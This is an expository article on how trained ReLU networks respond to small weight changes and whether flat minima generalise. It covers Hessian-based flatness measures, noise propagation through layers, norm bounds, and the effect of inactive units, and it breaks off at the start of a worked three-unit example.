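# How trained ReLU networks respond to small weight changes, and whether flat minima generalise

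## Weights, outputs and what a flat minimum is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs on a set of examples, the training data, are close to the right answers. In a large network, many different settings of the weights can achieve this. Such a solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely alter the network's error on the training data, and sharp if they raise it quickly. Since the 1990s some researchers have held that flat solutions also make fewer mistakes on new data. Others dispute this, and part of the dispute is about what "flat" means. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that different works have used the term "flatness" with slightly different meanings.

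### The network and its loss

One layer of hidden units is enough to work out most of the theory. Given an input x, a list of d numbers, hidden unit k computes a weighted sum plus a bias, its pre-activation:

zₖ(x) = wₖ · x + bₖ

The unit then applies the rectified linear function, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the results:

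f(x) = Σₖ vₖ max(zₖ(x), 0) + c

A unit with a negative pre-activation on some input is inactive on that input and adds nothing to the output. θ stands for all the weights, including biases. A network with d inputs and K hidden units has p = K(d + 2) + 1 weights, so one with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units has 1,201.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, study this network under the squared loss on n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ):

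L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers L.

The training data are only a sample, and what matters in use is the error on new data from the same source. Researchers estimate this with the test error, which is the error on examples kept out of training. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the generalisation gap as the expected loss on new data minus the training loss, and estimate it by test loss minus training loss. A network with a small gap can still predict poorly. For example, a network with a training loss of 0.30 and a test loss of 0.32 has a smaller gap than one with losses of 0.01 and 0.10, but its test loss is much higher. The distinction hardly matters for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, because their gap and test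 loss are nearly equal.

### Curvature at a minimum

Add a small vector δ to the trained weights. A Taylor expansion gives the new loss:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

At a minimum, the slope ∇L is zero, so only the last term remains. H is the Hessian, the p × p matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors are p perpendicular directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue λⱼ is the curvature along direction j, so a step of length r in that direction raises the loss by about ½λⱼr². None of the eigenvalues is negative at a minimum.

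ReLU has a kink at zero, so second derivatives do not exist at some settings of the weights. Liang and colleagues point out that these settings have measure zero, and that gradient descent from a random start avoids them with probability one if the learning rate does not shrink to zero. This settles the definition of H, but not how large δ can be before the expansion becomes inaccurate. A step of finite size can push a pre-activation past zero on some training example, and the quadratic formula ignores this.

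### Flatness measures that disagree

To compare two networks, we have to reduce each network's p eigenvalues to a single number. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the direction where the loss rises fastest. It determines the worst-case loss rise, the largest increase that any perturbation of length at most r can cause, which is ½λmax r² to second order. Dinh and colleagues derive the corresponding result for a version that divides the rise by one plus the loss.

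The trace, tr(H), is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and it fixes the average loss rise under Gaussian noise. Draw each component of δ independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Then

E[½ δᵀHδ] = ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ E[δᵢδⱼ] = ½σ² Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ = ½σ² tr(H)

because E[δᵢδⱼ] equals σ² when i = j and zero otherwise. So the average rise is half the noise variance times the trace. The slope term averages to zero whether or not training has reached a minimum. Worst-case flatness lacks this convenience: Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, note that away from a minimum the slope dominates the worst-case rise, so the same measure picks up a different property of the loss depending on how far training got.

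The two kinds of measure can rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders. Take two Hessians for a network with a hundred weights:

| Measure | A: one eigenvalue of 100, ninety-nine of 0 | B: a hundred eigenvalues of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 2 |
| Trace | 100 | 200 |
| Worst-case loss rise within radius r | 50r² | r² |
| Average loss rise, noise variance σ² | 50σ² | 100σ² |

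A is fifty times as sharp as B when measured by the largest eigenvalue, but half as sharp when measured by the trace. Gaussian noise on a hundred weights has a typical length of 10σ. The worst perturbation of that length raises A's loss by 5,000σ², a hundred times the average rise. For B, all perturbations of that length raise the loss equally, so the worst case equals the average.

Trained networks look more like A. *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models* (Arjevani and Field, 2020) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks trained on Gaussian inputs to imitate a target network. With d inputs and k hidden units, the Hessian has dk eigenvalues. At several families of minima, nearly all of them are close to zero, but some are large. The number of large eigenvalues grows in proportion to d, and their size grows in proportion to k. A random perturbation therefore usually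 has only a small component along the steep directions, so worst-case and average flatness differ greatly.

Penalising one of these measures can also lead training to a different solution than penalising the other. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, prove that, among solutions with equal training loss, penalising the worst-case rise over a small radius favours the one whose largest eigenvalue is smallest, while penalising the average rise favours the one with the smallest trace. Their example is a loss on four weights, F₁(x₁, x₂)x₃² + F₂(x₁, x₂)x₄², where F₁ is always larger than F₂. Every point with x₃ = x₄ = 0 has zero loss, and the curvatures there are proportional to F₁ and F₂. SAM is a training method that lowers the worst loss found close to the current weights. It moves along this plane to the point with the smallest F₁ when it uses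 all the data at every step, and to the point with the smallest F₁ + F₂ when it uses one example at a time.

Researchers disagree on which number to use. *Flatness After All?* (2025) describes the trace as the leading measure, cites experiments in which the largest eigenvalue correlates negatively with the generalisation gap, and argues for a third option, a "soft rank" that roughly counts the directions with appreciable curvature. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) objects to both older measures because the largest eigenvalue reflects only the top of the spectrum and the trace only the middle. The objection to the trace seems overstated, since the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and in a spectrum like A's the largest one supplies all of it.

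The size of the perturbation may matter more than any of this. Cheng and colleagues compute the trace and the largest eigenvalue both in the limit of tiny perturbations and at a finite scale. They scale the noise to the size of each weight, because a ReLU network's weights can be rescaled in ways that change the ordinary Hessian without changing any output. Their finite-scale trace is the average rise in loss under this noise, divided by σ². As σ shrinks, it tends to half the trace of a rescaled Hessian with entries |θᵢ|Hᵢⱼ|θⱼ|. The derivation above gives the same result if the noise on weight i has variance σ²θᵢ² instead of σ². In their experiments, the larger scale often accounted for generalisation much better, while the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue made less difference. If this result holds up, the Hessian is a convenient approximation, but researchers would do better to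 measure the finite-scale quantities directly.

### Stable outputs and stable loss

So far flatness has been about the loss. A network's outputs are a separate matter, and the Hessian shows how the two relate. Write gᵢ for the output gradient on example i, the vector of derivatives of f(xᵢ) with respect to all the weights. Differentiating the squared loss twice gives

H = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇²f(xᵢ)

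The first part, called the Gauss-Newton matrix, contains only output gradients. The second multiplies the curvature of the network function by the remaining error on each example. Zhao, Singh and Lucchi (2024) note in *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* that the second part becomes negligible near convergence because the errors become negligible. If the network fits every example exactly, the second part is zero and the trace of H is the mean squared length of the output gradients.

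The Hessian's trace comes from the output-gradient part alone, even when the network fits the data poorly. If all the weights but one are held fixed, the output of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of the remaining weight. Its second derivative is zero away from the kinks, so the error-weighted part has only zeros on its diagonal. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) similarly shows that in deep linear networks, which have no activation function, the blocks on the Hessian's diagonal come from the output-gradient part alone. The error-weighted part can still affect the largest eigenvalue, because it has off-diagonal entries that couple a unit's incoming weights to its outgoing weight.

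The relation between outputs and loss also has an exact form that needs no Taylor expansion. Let eᵢ be the remaining error on example i and Δᵢ the change that a weight perturbation makes to the output there. The squared loss then changes by

(1/n) Σᵢ (eᵢΔᵢ + ½Δᵢ²)

When all the training errors are zero, a small weight change raises the loss by half the mean squared change in the outputs, so the loss is stable if and only if the outputs on the training inputs are stable. If some errors remain, the outputs can change while the loss stays the same, because the fit can improve on one example and worsen on another.

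The equivalence fails under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, even when a network classifies every training example correctly. The output-gradient part of the Hessian then has an extra factor. For two classes, this factor is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of the right class, so at q = 0.999 it is about 0.001. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that once a classifier makes no training errors, scaling up its weights drives its sharpness towards zero, even in a linear model. This does not make the outputs more stable. Multiplying the output layer's weights by ten makes the output more confident, but it also makes the output's gradient with respect to the hidden layer's weights ten times as long.

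Both kinds of stability concern only the training inputs. Under squared loss with a perfect fit, the formula for the Hessian H does not contain the labels, so two networks with the same output gradients have the same Hessian, whether they fitted correct or random labels. Any link between flatness and test error must therefore depend on which functions a network can represent with small output gradients.

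### Precision, bits and the origin of the idea

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, gave a reason to expect flat minima to generalise. Suppose a sender has to transmit a trained network to someone who knows the inputs but not the labels. At a sharp minimum, the sender must specify each weight with high precision, since a rounding error would spoil the outputs. At a flat one, rough values are enough for many of the weights and take fewer bits.

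To count the bits, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber put a box around the trained weights. Its half-width along each axis is how far that weight may move, and the box is made as large as possible while keeping the squared change in the network's outputs below a small limit. The original notion of flatness is therefore based on output stability, and low training error is a separate requirement. The sender repeatedly halves the full range of values a weight may take, writing one bit each time to record which half contains the weight, until the remaining interval fits inside the box. Their experiments confined weights to the range from −30 to 30, so a weight with a tolerance of ±7.5 takes about two bits and one with a tolerance of ±0.0075 takes about twelve. Up to a constant, the total number of bits is minus the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths, so the largest box gives the shortest message.

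The principle of minimum description length connects short messages to good predictions. It favours the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. The reason is a counting argument. A description of b bits can single out at most 2ᵇ networks, so if b is small compared with the number of training examples, it is unlikely that any of these networks would fit the training data by luck and then fail on new data. Grosse (2022), in *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference*, connects this to a classic theorem that bounds the error of a rule picked from K candidates. The bound depends on log K, the number of bits needed to specify the rule.

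Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned the argument into a training method that penalises small boxes. On a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where no classifier can get below 9.27 per cent error, their ten networks came within 0.25 percentage points of that limit. Ten conventionally trained networks with the same starting weights were 1.10 to 1.37 points above it. It is hard to attribute this result to flatness alone, because the method also switched off all but one of the twenty hidden units, and a one-unit network suits this problem whatever its curvature. In all three stock-market tests, the method's average score was higher than that of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The smallest difference was 43.6 against 43.5, with 24 training examples, and the largest was 21.3 against 13.0.

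Dinh and colleagues criticise the theory's strong assumptions, such as a discrete set of possible functions. They suspect that the problem comes from moving from a Bayesian quantity that does not depend on the network's parametrisation to a notion of flatness that does. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber concede that if all target functions were equally likely, no method could be expected to do better than simply reducing the training error. Their argument therefore assumes that the world favours simple solutions, which they think it does. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) make the related point in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that some tasks require precision. In their synthetic experiments, networks that had to learn a tighter boundary between two classes ended up sharper but still generalised perfectly, so a short description is useful only if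 it describes the right function.

This raises three questions. First, what makes a network's outputs stable? For small perturbations, this means asking what keeps the output gradients small. Second, why does training lead some networks to flatter solutions than others, when the ordinary training loss has no term for flatness? Third, what, if anything, does a flat minimum tell us about test error? On the third question, Grosse warns that the Hessian is closely related to several other matrices, possibly including one that governs how strongly the output responds to changes in the input, so a correlation between flatness and generalisation may be due to one of those matrices instead.

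## How a random change in the weights reaches the output

The output gradient determines how far a small change in the weights moves the output. Fix an input x, write g for the output gradient there, and add a small vector δ to the weights. To first order, the output changes by g · δ. If the components of δ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the average change is zero and its variance is

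E[(g · δ)²] = Σⱼₖ gⱼgₖ E[δⱼδₖ] = σ² Σⱼ gⱼ² = σ²‖g‖²

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The output therefore has a standard deviation of σ‖g‖. The most harmful perturbation of length r points along g and changes the output by r‖g‖.

For one output on one input, average and worst-case sensitivity both depend only on ‖g‖, so they rank networks of the same size identically. They can rank networks differently on the loss because it averages over many examples, whose gradients may point in similar or different directions. Even on a single input, the worst-case change in the output is much larger than the typical change. Gaussian noise on p weights has a typical length of σ√p, and the worst perturbation of that length moves the output by σ√p‖g‖, which is √p times the standard deviation of the output change under the noise.

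### The gradient, layer by layer

In the network with one hidden layer, the derivative of f with respect to an outgoing weight vₖ is the unit's output, max(zₖ, 0). The derivative with respect to the incoming weights wₖ is vₖx if the unit is active and zero otherwise. For the bias bₖ it is vₖ or zero, and for the output bias c it is always 1. Adding up the squares gives

‖g‖² = 1 + Σ over active k of [zₖ² + vₖ²(‖x‖² + 1)]

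In the network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 1,201 weights, suppose that every input is 1, 50 units are active with a pre-activation of 1, and every outgoing weight is 0.1. The output is then 5 if c = 0, and ‖g‖² = 1 + 50 × 1.11 = 56.5, so ‖g‖ is about 7.5. Noise of 0.01 per weight gives an output standard deviation of 0.075. The worst perturbation of the same typical length changes the output by about 2.6, which is 35 times that standard deviation.

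This formula is an approximation for small noise. If no unit switches on or off, it leaves out only the product of the noise on each unit's outgoing weight and the noise on its pre-activation. These products add σ⁴(‖x‖² + 1) to the variance for each active unit. In the example, they increase the variance by 0.1 per cent at σ = 0.01 and by 10 per cent at σ = 0.1.

A deep network feeds the outputs of one hidden layer into the next. Leave out the biases and let Wₗ be the weight matrix of layer l, aₗ₋₁ the vector of activations that enters it, and Uₗ the noise on its weights. The disturbance ηₗ in that layer's pre-activations has two parts:

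ηₗ ≈ Wₗ (ηₗ₋₁ on the active units) + Uₗaₗ₋₁

The first part comes from earlier layers, and the second is new. Each component of the new part is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖aₗ₋₁‖, independent of the other components. Let qₗ be the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to layer l's pre-activations. The new noise then contributes σ²‖qₗ‖²‖aₗ₋₁‖² to the output variance. Noise in different layers is independent, so the total over D layers is

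σ² Σₗ ‖qₗ‖²‖aₗ₋₁‖²

This again equals σ²‖g‖², because the derivative of the output with respect to Wₗ is the matrix qₗaₗ₋₁ᵀ, whose squared length is ‖qₗ‖²‖aₗ₋₁‖². A layer therefore contributes a lot when it receives large activations and later layers amplify its output.

### A chain of ten units

Suppose a network is a chain of ten active units, one per layer, with every weight equal to 1, no biases and an input of 1. The output is the product of the ten weights, which is 1. Its derivative with respect to each weight is the product of the other nine, also 1, so ‖g‖ = √10. To first order, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each weight gives the output a standard deviation of 0.1 × √10, or about 0.316. The exact variance is 1.01¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.105, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.323.

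If an adversary can change each weight by at most 0.1, raising all ten gives 1.1¹⁰ = 2.59, so the output rises by 1.59. This perturbation has the same length as typical Gaussian noise, but its effect is five times as large. Most of the difference comes from alignment. Random changes partly cancel, and the chance that all ten are positive is only 1 in 1,024. When all ten are raised by 0.1, the first-order change is 10 × 0.1 = 1, about three times the standard deviation under Gaussian noise. The rest comes from compounding. Each raised weight multiplies an output that the earlier ones have already raised, which increases the change from 1 to 1.59.

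Depth makes the gap much wider. In a chain of 100 such units, the same noise gives the output a standard deviation of about 1.3, while the worst change of 0.1 per weight raises the output by about 13,780.

### A worst-case bound and why it is loose

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, prove a limit on the output change that holds for every perturbation below a certain size. They use the spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. In the lemma, ‖Wₗ‖ and ‖Uₗ‖ are spectral norms, B is the largest allowed length of the input, and the network has D layers of ReLU units without biases. If ‖Uₗ‖ ≤ ‖Wₗ‖/D in every layer, the output changes by at most

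e B (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_D‖) Σₗ ‖Uₗ‖/‖Wₗ‖

where e is about 2.718. The proof follows the disturbance through the layers. A layer multiplies the disturbance that it receives by at most ‖Wₗ‖ + ‖Uₗ‖, and it adds at most ‖Uₗ‖‖aₗ₋₁‖ of its own. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it cannot increase the disturbance. The condition on the size of the change limits compounding: each layer multiplies the disturbance by at most (1 + 1/D)‖Wₗ‖, and D factors of 1 + 1/D multiply to less than e.

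For the ten-unit chain, the condition allows each weight to change by at most 0.1, and the bound on the output change is 2.72. This is fairly close to the true worst case of 1.59, but more than eight times the standard deviation of the output change under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. The lemma applies to only about 2 per cent of these Gaussian draws, because it requires all ten weight changes to stay within ±0.1.

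With wide layers the bound is much looser. One example is a network of ten layers with 1,000 units each, all spectral norms equal to 1, an input of length 1 and noise of 0.0001 per weight. A random-matrix result used by Neyshabur and colleagues implies that, with probability at least one half, every noise matrix has a spectral norm below about 0.015. The lemma then limits the output change to 0.40, whereas the first-order formula gives a single output a standard deviation of at most 0.0001 × √10, or about 0.0003. The noise matrix stretches some input direction by up to 0.015, but the layer's actual activations are unlikely to lie along that direction, and the later layers respond to only part of the resulting disturbance. The lemma does not account for this because it must hold for all inputs and all perturbations of that size.

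The product of norms makes the bound loose in a second way. Take a layer with 100 inputs and 100 units that stretches one direction tenfold and leaves lengths in the other 99 unchanged. Its spectral norm is 10. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all 100 directions, so its mean squared length grows by a factor of (100 + 99)/100, and its typical length by about 1.4. If the stretched directions of successive layers are unrelated, then after ten such layers (ignoring ReLU) the product of norms is 10¹⁰, but typical noise has grown by a factor of only about 31. If the stretched directions line up, typical noise grows nearly tenfold per layer after the first, and the product of norms is much closer to the actual growth. How loose the bound is therefore depends on the network, and we have to measure it.

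### Noise in trained networks

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) trained VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then added Gaussian noise to one layer's input, scaled to 10 per cent of the input's length, and measured the relative error in each later layer, which is the length of the disturbance divided by the length of the undisturbed vector. The relative error fell rapidly from layer to layer, wherever they injected the noise.

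They put noise into the activations and left the weights alone, but the result carries over fairly directly. In a fully connected layer, weight noise reaches the pre-activations as independent Gaussian noise, as derived above, and from there the later layers treat it like any other disturbance. (Convolutional layers reuse the same weights at many positions in the image, which makes the disturbances correlated, so for VGG-19 the match is only approximate.)

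Relative error can shrink when a layer's ordinary activations lie along a direction that the layer stretches. In the earlier example of a direction stretched tenfold, such activations grow by a factor of 10 while Gaussian noise grows by a factor of 1.4, so noise that was 10 per cent as long as the activations becomes 1.4 per cent as long. Arora and colleagues measure this alignment with the "layer cushion". For one input, this is the length of the layer's output divided by the product of the input's length and the root of the sum of the layer's squared weights. A larger cushion means less relative noise. The cushion was much larger in the trained VGG-19 than in a network with random weights, especially from the eighth layer up, where most of the weights are, so training causes at least part of the shrinking.

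Layer cushions also seem to depend on whether the training labels are correct. Arora and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, one on the correct CIFAR-10 labels and one on shuffled labels. Both reached 100 per cent training accuracy, but validation accuracy was 77.22 per cent with the correct labels and 9.86 per cent with the shuffled ones. The network trained on correct labels had larger layer cushions. This is suggestive, but it compares only two networks, one that generalises well and one that does not generalise at all.

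A layer with this kind of stability still works when its weights are described only roughly. Arora and colleagues compute how many numbers are enough to describe each layer of VGG-19, leaving out factors for depth and logarithms. Layer 12 has 2.36 million weights and needs about 23,000 numbers. For layer 6, the count is nearly six times the actual number of weights, so the method does not compress it. The resulting guarantee on test error covers only the compressed network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extends it to the original.

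Relative error is a different quantity from the variance σ²‖g‖². A layer that multiplies its input by ten makes the disturbance ten times as large but leaves the relative error unchanged. Training can therefore reduce a network's relative error while its output gradient grows.

### First-layer weights and inputs

A network's first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so a change in the input can have the same effect as a change in the weights. If the input moves from x to x + u, the first layer's pre-activations change by W₁u. The weight change V = W₁u xᵀ/‖x‖² also changes them by Vx = W₁u, so the output moves by exactly the same amount. The length of V is at most ‖W₁‖‖u‖/‖x‖. If ‖W₁‖ = 2 and ‖x‖ = 10, a weight change of length 0.2 or less can reproduce the effect of any input change of length 1.

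The gradients are related in the same way. Write q for the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to W₁x. Then

derivative with respect to W₁ = q xᵀ, derivative with respect to x = W₁ᵀq

The first has length ‖q‖‖x‖ and the second has length at most ‖W₁‖‖q‖, so sensitivity to the input is at most ‖W₁‖/‖x‖ times sensitivity to the first-layer weights. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, average the squares of this inequality over the training set. At a perfect fit under squared loss, the trace of the Hessian is the mean squared length of the output gradients, which gives

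mean squared input gradient ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖xᵢ‖²) × tr(H)

If a minimum is flat, as measured by the trace, the network's function therefore varies slowly near the training inputs, as long as the first-layer weights are not too large and no training input is too small. Ma and Ying offer this as an explanation of why flat minima generalise. Smoothness alone does not guarantee low test error, because a smooth function can still be wrong between the training points. Their theorem also assumes that most test inputs lie close to a training input.

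The implication also holds in only one direction, because rescaling a ReLU network can raise the trace without limit while leaving the function unchanged. Ma and Ying argue that training does not produce such unbalanced networks, because it roughly preserves the balance between the sizes of neighbouring layers. In their fully connected network, the norm of the first layer rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 training steps, then barely changed through step 50,000. This stability is reassuring, but the initial rise alone makes the bound almost five times looser.

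Their experiments compare the two gradients directly:

- a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 units, trained on five classes of FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing
- a small VGG-type convolutional network, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10
- a 14-layer residual network, trained on ten classes of CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with more classes

Ma and Ying trained each network by stochastic gradient descent, which computes every step from a small batch of examples. They varied the batch size and the learning rate, with five runs per setting. Networks with small weight gradients also had small input gradients, and both tended to be small after training with large learning rates or small batches. Ma and Ying call the correlations strong but give only scatter plots.

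Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, point out that the inequality alone does not predict these correlations, because the factor in front of the trace varies between networks and can hide the relation. They trained 100 VGG-11 networks and 100 LeNets (also convolutional) on CIFAR-10, and 100 four-layer fully connected networks on FashionMNIST. Sharpness, measured by the square root of the trace, correlated positively with input sensitivity for all three types. For the fully connected networks, however, a tightened version of Ma and Ying's bound correlated negatively with the input sensitivity it bounds. In one of these networks, most of the slack in the bound came from replacing the gradient of the first-layer weights with the gradient of all the weights. When Chen and colleagues applied the inequality to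 every layer and added up the results, the two sides correlated positively in every experiment.

They also tested 181 pretrained vision transformers, a newer type of image network. For these models, the relation appeared only after they adjusted sharpness for the size of the weights and input sensitivity for the size of the inputs. Even then, the MobileViT models and two FastViT models lay far from the trend. Comparing raw sensitivities across architectures therefore seems unwise.

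The link between weight sensitivity and input sensitivity is better supported than the link between either one and test error. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, sharpness correlated more closely with their measures of input sensitivity than with the generalisation gap. They add that low sensitivity is sometimes undesirable. For example, if someone asks a language model to find one fact in a long text, a small change to the question should change the answer completely. Low sensitivity on the training inputs also may not extend to new ones. When they trained VGG-11, sharpness on held-out images rose during training, and it was higher still on the images that the network misclassified.

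### When a change in output changes a prediction

A classifier has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output. Its margin on an example is the output for the right class minus the largest of the other outputs. Noise affects accuracy only when it eliminates this margin. If the outputs for three classes are 7, 4 and 1, and the first class is right, the margin is 3, and the prediction stays the same as long as no output changes by 1.5 or more. A change that raises all three outputs equally does not affect the prediction.

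For random noise, the variance formula also applies to the difference between two outputs. The standard deviation of that difference is about σG, where G is the length of its gradient. If σG = 0.5, an output that is 2 below the largest exceeds it in about 3 of 100,000 draws, and one that is 0.5 below exceeds it in 16 per cent of them. Most of the accuracy lost to small noise therefore comes from examples that the network classified correctly by a small margin.

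Arora and colleagues consider the simplest case, a linear classifier whose weight vector and inputs all have length 1. Adding noise of variance σ² to each weight gives the output a variance of σ², however many weights there are, so whether the noise changes the predicted class depends on how large the margin is relative to σ. For deep networks, Neyshabur and colleagues combine the lemma with a PAC-Bayes bound on test error, and use the margin to set how much noise their theorem allows. They require that, with probability at least one half, every output changes by less than γ/4 on every input, where γ is the chosen margin. The difference between any two outputs then changes by less than γ/2.

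Weight noise can raise the loss even when it is too small to change the prediction. Suppose a two-class network with squared loss fits the targets 1 and 0 exactly, and noise moves its outputs to 0.7 and 0.3. The loss on that example rises from 0 to 0.09, but the prediction is still correct. Two networks can therefore lose the same accuracy under weight noise even though one has a much sharper training loss.

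## What switched-off ReLU units do to flatness

The formula for the output gradient in a network with one hidden layer sums over active units only. When a unit is inactive on an input, its output and the slope of ReLU are both zero, so the derivatives with respect to its outgoing weight, incoming weights and bias are all zero. An inactive unit with d inputs therefore makes d + 2 entries of the gradient zero, however large its parameters are.

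Small changes to a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leave the network's output unchanged only if the unit's output and slope are both zero. A tanh unit outputs zero when its pre-activation is zero, but its slope there is 1, so its output still responds to its incoming weights. If an active ReLU unit has an outgoing weight of zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the network's output, but the derivative with respect to the outgoing weight is zₖ, which is positive.

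The same argument holds for any hidden unit in a deep network. The unit's zero slope also stops weights in earlier layers from having any effect through it.

### How far the weights can move

Zero derivatives only guarantee that the output changes slowly near the current weights. With an inactive ReLU unit, the output does not change at all until the pre-activation reaches zero. To find out how far away that is, append a 1 to the input, so that the pre-activation is the product of (w, b) and (x, 1). Changing (w, b) by a vector u changes the pre-activation by u · (x, 1), which is at most ‖u‖ times the length of (x, 1). The shortest change that brings the unit to the point of switching on therefore has length

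|z| / √(‖x‖² + 1)

and points along (x, 1). Any shorter change to the incoming weights and bias leaves the output exactly as it was, whatever happens to the outgoing weight.

Gaussian noise on these parameters gives the pre-activation a standard deviation of σ√(‖x‖² + 1), so the switching distance divided by σ is the number of standard deviations the unit is from switching on. For example, a unit with ten inputs, all equal to 1, and a pre-activation of −1 has a switching distance of 0.30. With noise of 0.1 per parameter, it is 3.0 standard deviations from switching on and switches on in about 1 of 800 draws. The noise on its eleven incoming parameters has a typical length of 0.33, longer than the switching distance, but most of that noise is perpendicular to (x, 1) and does not affect the pre-activation.

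The switching distance depends on the relative scale of the weights in different layers. If we double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the network's outputs stay the same but the switching distance doubles. The distance also counts only changes to the unit's own parameters. In a deep network, noise in earlier layers can also switch the unit on by changing the activations that enter it.

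### Permanently inactive units

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a paper on removing unneeded units during training, calls a unit inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set. The switching distance of such a unit is the smallest of its distances on the individual training inputs. Within this distance, no training output changes, so the loss is constant for any loss function. All second derivatives that involve the unit's parameters are zero, which adds d + 2 zero eigenvalues to the Hessian and limits its rank.

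The flat region often extends much further than the switching distance. The outgoing weight can take any value. The incoming weights and bias can all be multiplied by the same positive factor, however large, since this leaves every pre-activation negative.

These flat directions also keep the unit from learning, because its weights receive no gradient from the training loss. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* notes that this makes recovery difficult. In a deep network, changes in earlier layers can still switch the unit back on. In the network with one hidden layer, the unit's inputs come straight from the fixed training data, so plain gradient descent never moves its weights again.

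A network can be flat in this sense and still fit the data badly. *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks, Part 2* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which biases of −20 switch off every hidden unit on every training example. The loss then stays at 1 under any small change to the weight vectors, so the solution is perfectly flat by any measure based on the Hessian, although the network has learned nothing. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) finds a partial version in a network with two hidden units. At some of its local minima, both units are inactive on all the examples that the network gets wrong, and small weight changes cannot activate them there.

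### Units that are active on a few inputs

A unit that only some training inputs activate still contributes curvature. Under squared loss, unit k adds the following to the trace of the Hessian:

(1/n) Σ over inputs that activate k of [zₖ(xᵢ)² + vₖ²(‖xᵢ‖² + 1)]

A unit's contribution to the trace is the share of training inputs that activate it, multiplied by the average of the bracketed term over those inputs. Suppose that term is always 12, as it is when the unit receives ten values equal to 1 and has a pre-activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. A unit active on all training inputs then adds 12 to the trace, and one active on 1 per cent of them adds 0.12.

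On the few training inputs that activate the unit, noise on its parameters still gives the output a variance of 12σ², the same as if the unit were always active. The loss averaged over the training set is flat because these inputs are rare, but a large outgoing weight can cancel the effect of their rarity.

Activation sparsity means that only a small share of hidden units is non-zero on a typical input, so the average unit is active on only a small share of inputs. Whether a sparse network is flat depends on how the active units make up for the inactive ones. In the earlier example with 50 active units, each with a pre-activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, ‖g‖² was 56.5 and the output was 5. If only 5 units are active and nothing else changes, ‖g‖² falls to 6.55, but the output falls to 0.5. To restore the output, the outgoing weights have to increase to 1, which raises ‖g‖² to 61.

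Part of this comes from how each unit's size is split between its incoming and outgoing weights. If we rescale every unit, without changing the output, to make the gradient on this input as small as possible, ‖g‖² is 34.2 in both networks. This minimum is 1 + 2√(‖x‖² + 1) Σ|vₖzₖ|, so it depends on the total size of the units' contributions, not their number. On a single input, sparsity therefore lowers the minimum only if it removes contributions that would have cancelled each other.

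### Units near zero

The Hessian is calculated with each ReLU unit fixed as on or off, so a unit with a pre-activation slightly above zero counts as linear and one slightly below zero counts as absent. Both descriptions are wrong when the noise is large compared with the change needed to switch the unit on or off.

*Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2021) studies networks with one-dimensional inputs from an interval. It distinguishes inactive units from "semi-inactive" ones, which output zero on the whole interval but have a pre-activation that reaches zero at one point. An inactive unit stays inactive under any small enough perturbation, but a semi-inactive one may switch on.

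With noise of standard deviation s in the pre-activation z, the unit's average output is

E[max(z + noise, 0)] = z Φ(z/s) + s φ(z/s)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. This average is always larger than the noiseless output max(z, 0), because ReLU cuts off the negative values and keeps the positive ones. The first-order formula, which predicts no change in the average, misses this.

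### A network of three units

An example network has one input, three hidden units and no output bias. The input is 1, and every parameter receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. Each pre-activation then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
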